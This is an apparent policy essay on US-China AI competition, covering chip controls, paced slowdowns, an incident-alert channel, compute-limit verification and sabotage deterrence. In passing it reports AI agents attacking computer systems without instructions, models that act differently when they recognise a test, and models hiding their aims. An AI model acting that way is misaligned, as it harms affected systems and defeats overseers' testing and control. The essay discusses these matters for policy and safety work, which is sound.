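In its paper on 2028, Anthropic argued that tighter controls on both chips and distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's figures support the lower end, since they put China about 13 months behind if it couldn't distil. To gain the other 11 or so months, the United States would have to double its compute advantage more than three times, from 16-fold to roughly 170-fold. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

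### What the controls cost

China can retaliate. It threatened countermeasures against the new American curbs just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and the next deadline for extending the wider trade truce is 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warned that new Chinese limits on rare earths would wreck the truce. American industry depends on these minerals, so China could do damage far outside AI.

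Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, who has a financial interest in the matter, argues that selling Nvidia's chips to Chinese developers keeps them using American technology. His argument has some merit, but Beijing seems to want self-reliance whatever Washington does. After the United States approved sales of the H200 to China, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap but still faced major bottlenecks. Self-reliance is therefore more of a danger over many years than during a slowdown of one or two.

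American companies probably lose less from not selling chips to China than they claim. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027, so other buyers would take most of the chips that don't go to China.

Mistrust may be the most serious drawback of the controls for anyone who hopes China will eventually slow down too. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have begun to call theft and a threat to national security. People who see the controls that way will also distrust an American proposal for a joint slowdown. In the formal models, a wider gap makes a race safer only if it doesn't raise enmity too much.

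The New Indian Express raises a related objection to Amodei's plan, which asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that keeps racing stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips doesn't increase that fear. Amodei could reply that chip controls only need to limit how fast China can go while American companies work on safety, even if they don't persuade China to stop. That is a fair reply for a slowdown of several months, but a slowdown of several years would probably require China to want one too.

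### How far ahead is far enough?

Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead, and that it could then be more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better", and that the need to get ahead first would become a permanent argument against regulation.

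Qian thinks the problem is mostly psychological. Chinese models have stayed months behind, but people who fear losing the race turn to other Chinese strengths that supposedly cancel out the American lead. She argues that most of these matter little during a slowdown:

- **Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Salaries at Chinese AI companies are about an eighth of those at American ones.
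- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

The point about electricity is convincing as long as chips are the main shortage. The talent figures are less reassuring than they look, because they track people who had already settled in America. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more top researchers who earned their undergraduate degrees in China are staying there. But a new generation of researchers wouldn't overturn a lead within a year, and Qian claims only that such advantages won't matter during a slowdown.

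The best argument against slowing down is that a small lead leaves little room for error. David Sacks said that America was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Suppose the United States believes it is seven months ahead and slows down by six months. If its true lead is four months, it will end up two months behind. It might also notice the mistake too late, because a Chinese company could keep its best model secret. It therefore makes sense to keep part of the lead in reserve. A country with a 13-month lead could keep the same reserve and still have much more time for safety.

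That justifies keeping a reserve, but not an unlimited one. A government could decide in advance, for example, to slow down whenever the best estimate of its lead was above six months and to speed up again if it fell below four. Amodei's rule limits how much democracies can slow down but doesn't specify the lead at which they should start. Without such a number, officials can keep asking for a larger lead each time theirs grows, as Qian fears. Faster research is one obvious way to get a larger lead, but a government that relied on recursive self-improvement for this would be speeding up the process that pacing is meant to restrain.

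Companies have shown a few signs of giving up time for safety. Besides the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If his account is right, this is a better example of a company giving up some of its lead for safety than the summer's pauses, which followed attacks on real computer systems.

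But six weeks is only about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone. One company's delay doesn't reduce the national lead if another American company stays on schedule. The company that waits loses ground to its competitors, which is why Amodei wants a law that applies to all of them.

The American government has not yet slowed AI development to make it safer. It has been willing to risk part of its lead for trade by approving the sale of H200 chips to China, but Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy them.

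## What can rival states agree on while they compete?

A slowdown of several years would probably need China's cooperation. So far the American and Chinese governments haven't agreed to any slowdown, but in September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

### The September agreement

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system. Fortune described it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc noted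 in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). This omission probably helped, because neither side had to make concessions in their biggest technology dispute.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its own version of the results. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

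| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | An agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | An agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |

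Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Trump uses his term for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same technology. But researchers usually reserve the word superintelligence for AI much smarter than people, so an official who wanted to keep an embarrassing incident quiet could claim that the US-China channel covered only AI of that kind.

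It is also unclear what would count as the next exchange. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean Trump and Xi's meeting in November. If so, the presidents could keep the promise by talking for a few minutes, and specialists might never meet.

Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

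### What is operating so far

Bessent gave more detail on the plan in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

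Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Xi raised AI safety, but Trump's opening remarks were about Iran, energy and trade, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. That would go well beyond Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained which military decisions this covers or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Global Times (2026) account of the meeting didn't mention such an agreement, only Xi's general call to keep AI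 under human control.

By December, the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, according to Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. They or their staff may have met privately, but neither government has announced a session of specialists or a working channel.

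Other parts of the relationship moved faster. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to create in May, met by video on 13 November. Its farm group held talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Defence officials held two rounds of talks that month, one on crisis communication and one on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The militaries had also promised a memorandum on crisis communication. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that disagreements within the American administration were slowing it down.

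The lack of AI meetings therefore doesn't come from a general refusal to talk. The trade and military talks have assigned officials and familiar subjects, while the AI talks still need a purpose. Trump and Xi's next chance to tell their AI officials what the talks are for was at the G20 summit in Miami, a few days away.

### Why warnings are easier to agree on than limits

Incident reporting does a country little harm if its rival cheats because, unlike a limit on training, it doesn't slow the country's AI companies. If the rival never reports anything, the country knows about as much as it did before the reporting channel existed. It could end up worse off, though, if it treats the rival's silence as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

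The two governments can also warn each other without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. At a Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), his reasons were that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. A few years of incident reports might supply some of that data.

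The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on warnings before they agreed on limits. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about certain nuclear accidents, and eight months later they signed their first limits on missile numbers. The order is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the warnings led to the limits, because the 1971 agreement came out of the same negotiations as the missile limits and both sides already had good reasons to want those limits.

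### What the channel still needs

The governments need to decide what counts as an AI incident. Gong Ke, the Chinese adviser who compared AI to aviation, has urged them to align their definitions and settle which incidents each side must report. The 1971 agreement covered accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. Its negotiators had an easier job because a detonation is a definite physical event, whereas misbehaviour by AI ranges from a chatbot's lie to an attack on a power grid.

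Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as an incident depends on how the term is defined. OpenAI's agents caused one if it means an AI system attacking computers without instructions, but probably not if the attack must also cause serious damage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested at the Brookings event that the two governments should communicate about incidents that cross borders or might. That would leave out many domestic failures, but officials could still argue about whether the Hugging Face attack counted, because the company has users around the world.

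The channel is likely to be most useful for accidents and crimes, and least useful for attacks that either state ordered. If Chinese intelligence officers used AI to break into an American water company, Washington would consider it a very serious AI incident, but Beijing would not report its own operation. If criminals used a Chinese model for a similar attack, both governments could have an interest in stopping them.

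A reporting threshold is hard to set even with a good definition. Officials will miss important reports among the minor ones if it is too low, and they will hear nothing until a disaster if it is too high. Reports also need a deadline, because a warning about a spreading cyberattack may be worthless a week later. Governments can report only what companies notice and pass on, and companies can miss incidents, as Anthropic did when it first searched its own records. A useful channel therefore depends partly on domestic rules that make companies look for incidents and report them quickly.

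Misuse of the information may be the hardest problem. If the United States reported that a model had found a way into a widely used operating system, Chinese engineers would know to fix the flaw, but Chinese hackers could also exploit it. A report could reveal what an unreleased model can do, or become an argument for new sanctions. Both governments might also use the channel to gather intelligence. Chow reports that former American officials supported the talks because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose as little as possible.

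Some of this risk is avoidable. An initial warning could describe the effects of an incident and how to recognise it, leaving out the method until companies had repaired the flaw. Governments could also promise not to use reports in trade disputes, though such a promise would be hard to enforce. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start with limited information about incidents, including discussions of what is already public, and add to it over time. Discussing public information would teach each side little about the incidents themselves, but it would show officials whether the two countries judge the same event the same way, which they need to know before agreeing on a threshold.

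An alert channel also needs someone to answer it. Public statements don't explain who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Existing channels have failed because one side didn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call. Regular tests between technical staff would make unanswered alerts less likely, because answering would be routine and wouldn't require a political decision.

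### What else could they work on?

The table lists possible subjects of cooperation, roughly from least to most likely to leak something valuable. The order is based on the risks that Bucknall and colleagues identified in joint safety research, and the two areas they favoured, verification and written safety protocols, are near the top. The other placements are inferences from those risks, and the order could change with the details.

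| Subject | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|
| Definitions of incidents and emergency contacts | Almost nothing |
| Methods for checking how much compute a developer used | Some knowledge of chips and data centres, but little help in building better models |
| Written procedures for testing, approving and stopping a model | Some idea of how a developer makes decisions |
| Designs for containing AI agents during tests | Better containment, and perhaps clues about how to attack the other side's |
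| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Knowledge of weapons or of what an unreleased model can do |
| Methods for making models follow instructions | AI that is safer but also more useful, including to an army |

Bessent's offer to exchange best practices for testing could fall into two of these categories. American officials would reveal little by explaining when developers should test a model and who should be able to stop its release. They would reveal far more by sharing detailed test questions about making viruses. A published test may also stop working, because developers can train their models to pass it.

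Sheehan suggested some promising technical exchanges, on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing agents. Developers in both countries need sandboxes that work. An American company could describe the general design of a strong one without revealing its model's weights or its own testing software. This would help a rival run dangerous experiments more safely without directly making its models more capable, though the rival might then run more such experiments.

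### How America shared a nuclear safety idea

Rendall and colleagues cited permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for sharing a way to align AI. The history of these locks shows why this particular idea was easy to share.

In late 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear weapons mounted on allied aircraft, some guarded by a single American soldier. Engineers were already working on a lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that neither allied troops nor a rogue officer could use them without authority. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech at the University of Michigan to encourage the Soviet Union to take similar precautions.

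McNaughton could do this because the idea was simple. A Soviet engineer who learned that the Americans had put coded locks on their warheads could design a similar lock without American blueprints. So the Americans didn't have to reveal how their own locks worked or where they might fail, and the Soviet Union didn't have to let foreigners near its weapons.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether rivals can share it. People can explain a simple method in general terms, but a complicated one depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and can't fully write down. Sharing it requires experts from both countries to work together for a long time, which takes more trust and gives them more chances to learn each other's secrets. Ding contrasts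 the Soviet case with the 1990s, when US locks had become more sophisticated and the United States did not share them with China.

AI safety includes both kinds of knowledge. The advice to keep a second barrier between an agent and the internet is simple, and Anthropic's incidents show why a developer might need it. Finding out whether a model is hiding its aims is much harder, and success may depend on experience with that developer's models and tools. On Ding's argument, an official dialogue could pass on the advice about barriers fairly quickly, but teaching others to detect hidden aims would require the long contact between researchers that security officials worry about.

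The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Engineers can test a lock by trying to open it without the code, but nobody has a method known to control superintelligence, so the United States has no finished solution to share. Soviet leaders also had a strong interest in keeping their own officers from firing weapons without permission, so a lock increased their power, but a safety measure that delayed an AI project would frustrate leaders who wanted results. And the American government controlled what it told Moscow about its locks, whereas private companies hold most of the important knowledge about frontier AI and may not want to give it to competitors.

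It is also hard to tell how much McNaughton's speech helped. Soviet leaders already kept nuclear warheads under tight control and might have developed better locks anyway. The precedent is good evidence that a government will help a bitter rival be more careful when it gives up little by doing so, but weaker evidence that the help makes much difference. The precedent also involved no limit on weapons, and both countries built thousands more after 1962.

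### How could anyone check a limit on training?

The usual proposal for limiting AI development is to cap the compute used in a training run, because large runs need many specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Suppose two countries banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would do about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so completing a run at the limit in that time would take about 32,000 such chips.

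Inspectors could start with records of how many chips factories had made and who had bought them, then visit the declared data centres and count the chips. They would also have to check what the chips had been used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights of the model it is training. The developer keeps a record of every large training run. Inspectors later choose some chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the records, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the records are genuine. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be a sign of cheating.

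Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a secret run used 10% of the chips in a data centre and inspectors checked 20 at random, they would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of picking at least one chip used in the run. With 44 chips, the chance would be 99%. This assumes that the fingerprints can't be forged and that inspectors know about the data centre.

Undeclared data centres are the most obvious weakness. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 32,000 chips would use 45 megawatts, which might show up in satellite images or electricity records. But a cheater willing to wait could instead use 3,200 chips for 900 days. That would need only 4.5 megawatts, which is much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. Smuggled chips would be missing from official records, and chips already in use might not support reliable fingerprints.

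A fixed limit also gets weaker over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, after three years a developer could reach the same capability with an eighth of the compute, or about 4,000 chips for 90 days. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary companies. An agreement on compute might therefore hold for several years but become very intrusive if it had to last for decades.

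Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks similar to serving customers. Limits on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to check. To enforce a waiting period like Amodei's, inspectors would need to know whether a company's researchers had used a new model to help build the next one. Counting chips can't show that, so inspectors would need access to internal records and staff. It is easier to imagine an American company giving that access to American auditors than to Chinese ones.

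In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often identical and closely connected, so inspectors checking a limit would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since those that refused could lose access to lucrative markets.

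That might reduce the risk that one country mistakes a commercial project for a weapon. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, since a misaligned civilian model could be just as dangerous as a military one. A cartel of leading companies could also keep smaller competitors out, which is what David Sacks feared safety rules would do.

### Deterrence as a substitute for trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) look for stability without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They rely on mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat of sabotage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discussed. They think the major powers are already close to deterring each other this way, because no state that feared for its survival would let a rival build superintelligence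 without trying to stop it.

In their account, a state could respond in steps. It could spy on a rival's project, then secretly interfere with a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. If that failed, it could bomb them. The prospect of this response should deter a government from trying to dominate the world with AI. To reduce the risk of escalation, they recommend making the steps clear in advance, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

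Besides requiring little trust, the proposal could make agreements easier, since a government that expected sabotage would have a reason to let inspectors confirm that it wasn't building anything dangerous. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that is hard to miss, whereas a state following this proposal would have to recognise a rival's bid for superintelligence early enough to stop it.

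That would be difficult even with good intelligence. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is such a bid, and a spy agency correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous projects but wrongly suspects 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly suspect 45 and wrongly suspect 95. A government that attacked every suspected project would be wrong about two thirds of the time. These numbers are invented, but whenever dangerous projects are rare, even a small rate of false alarms produces many mistaken attacks.

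Capabilities may also grow gradually, without an obvious point where a commercial project becomes a threat. A government could therefore attack too early and risk war over an ordinary product, or wait until it was too late. Sabotage may not achieve much either, because a developer with backups could restart a damaged training run within weeks. The attacker might have to strike repeatedly, with a greater risk of retaliation each time.

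In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller asks how a state could avert attacks on its AI projects. It could protect and hide them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals through openness and shared technology. Hiding them would also give a nervous rival less evidence that they were harmless. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Reassurance fits best with the September agreement, but it requires some of the trust that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

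If a training run suddenly failed or a model began attacking other systems, officials might not be able to tell at first whether the cause was an accident or sabotage. A working incident channel could help by letting them ask the country they suspected before they retaliated, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.
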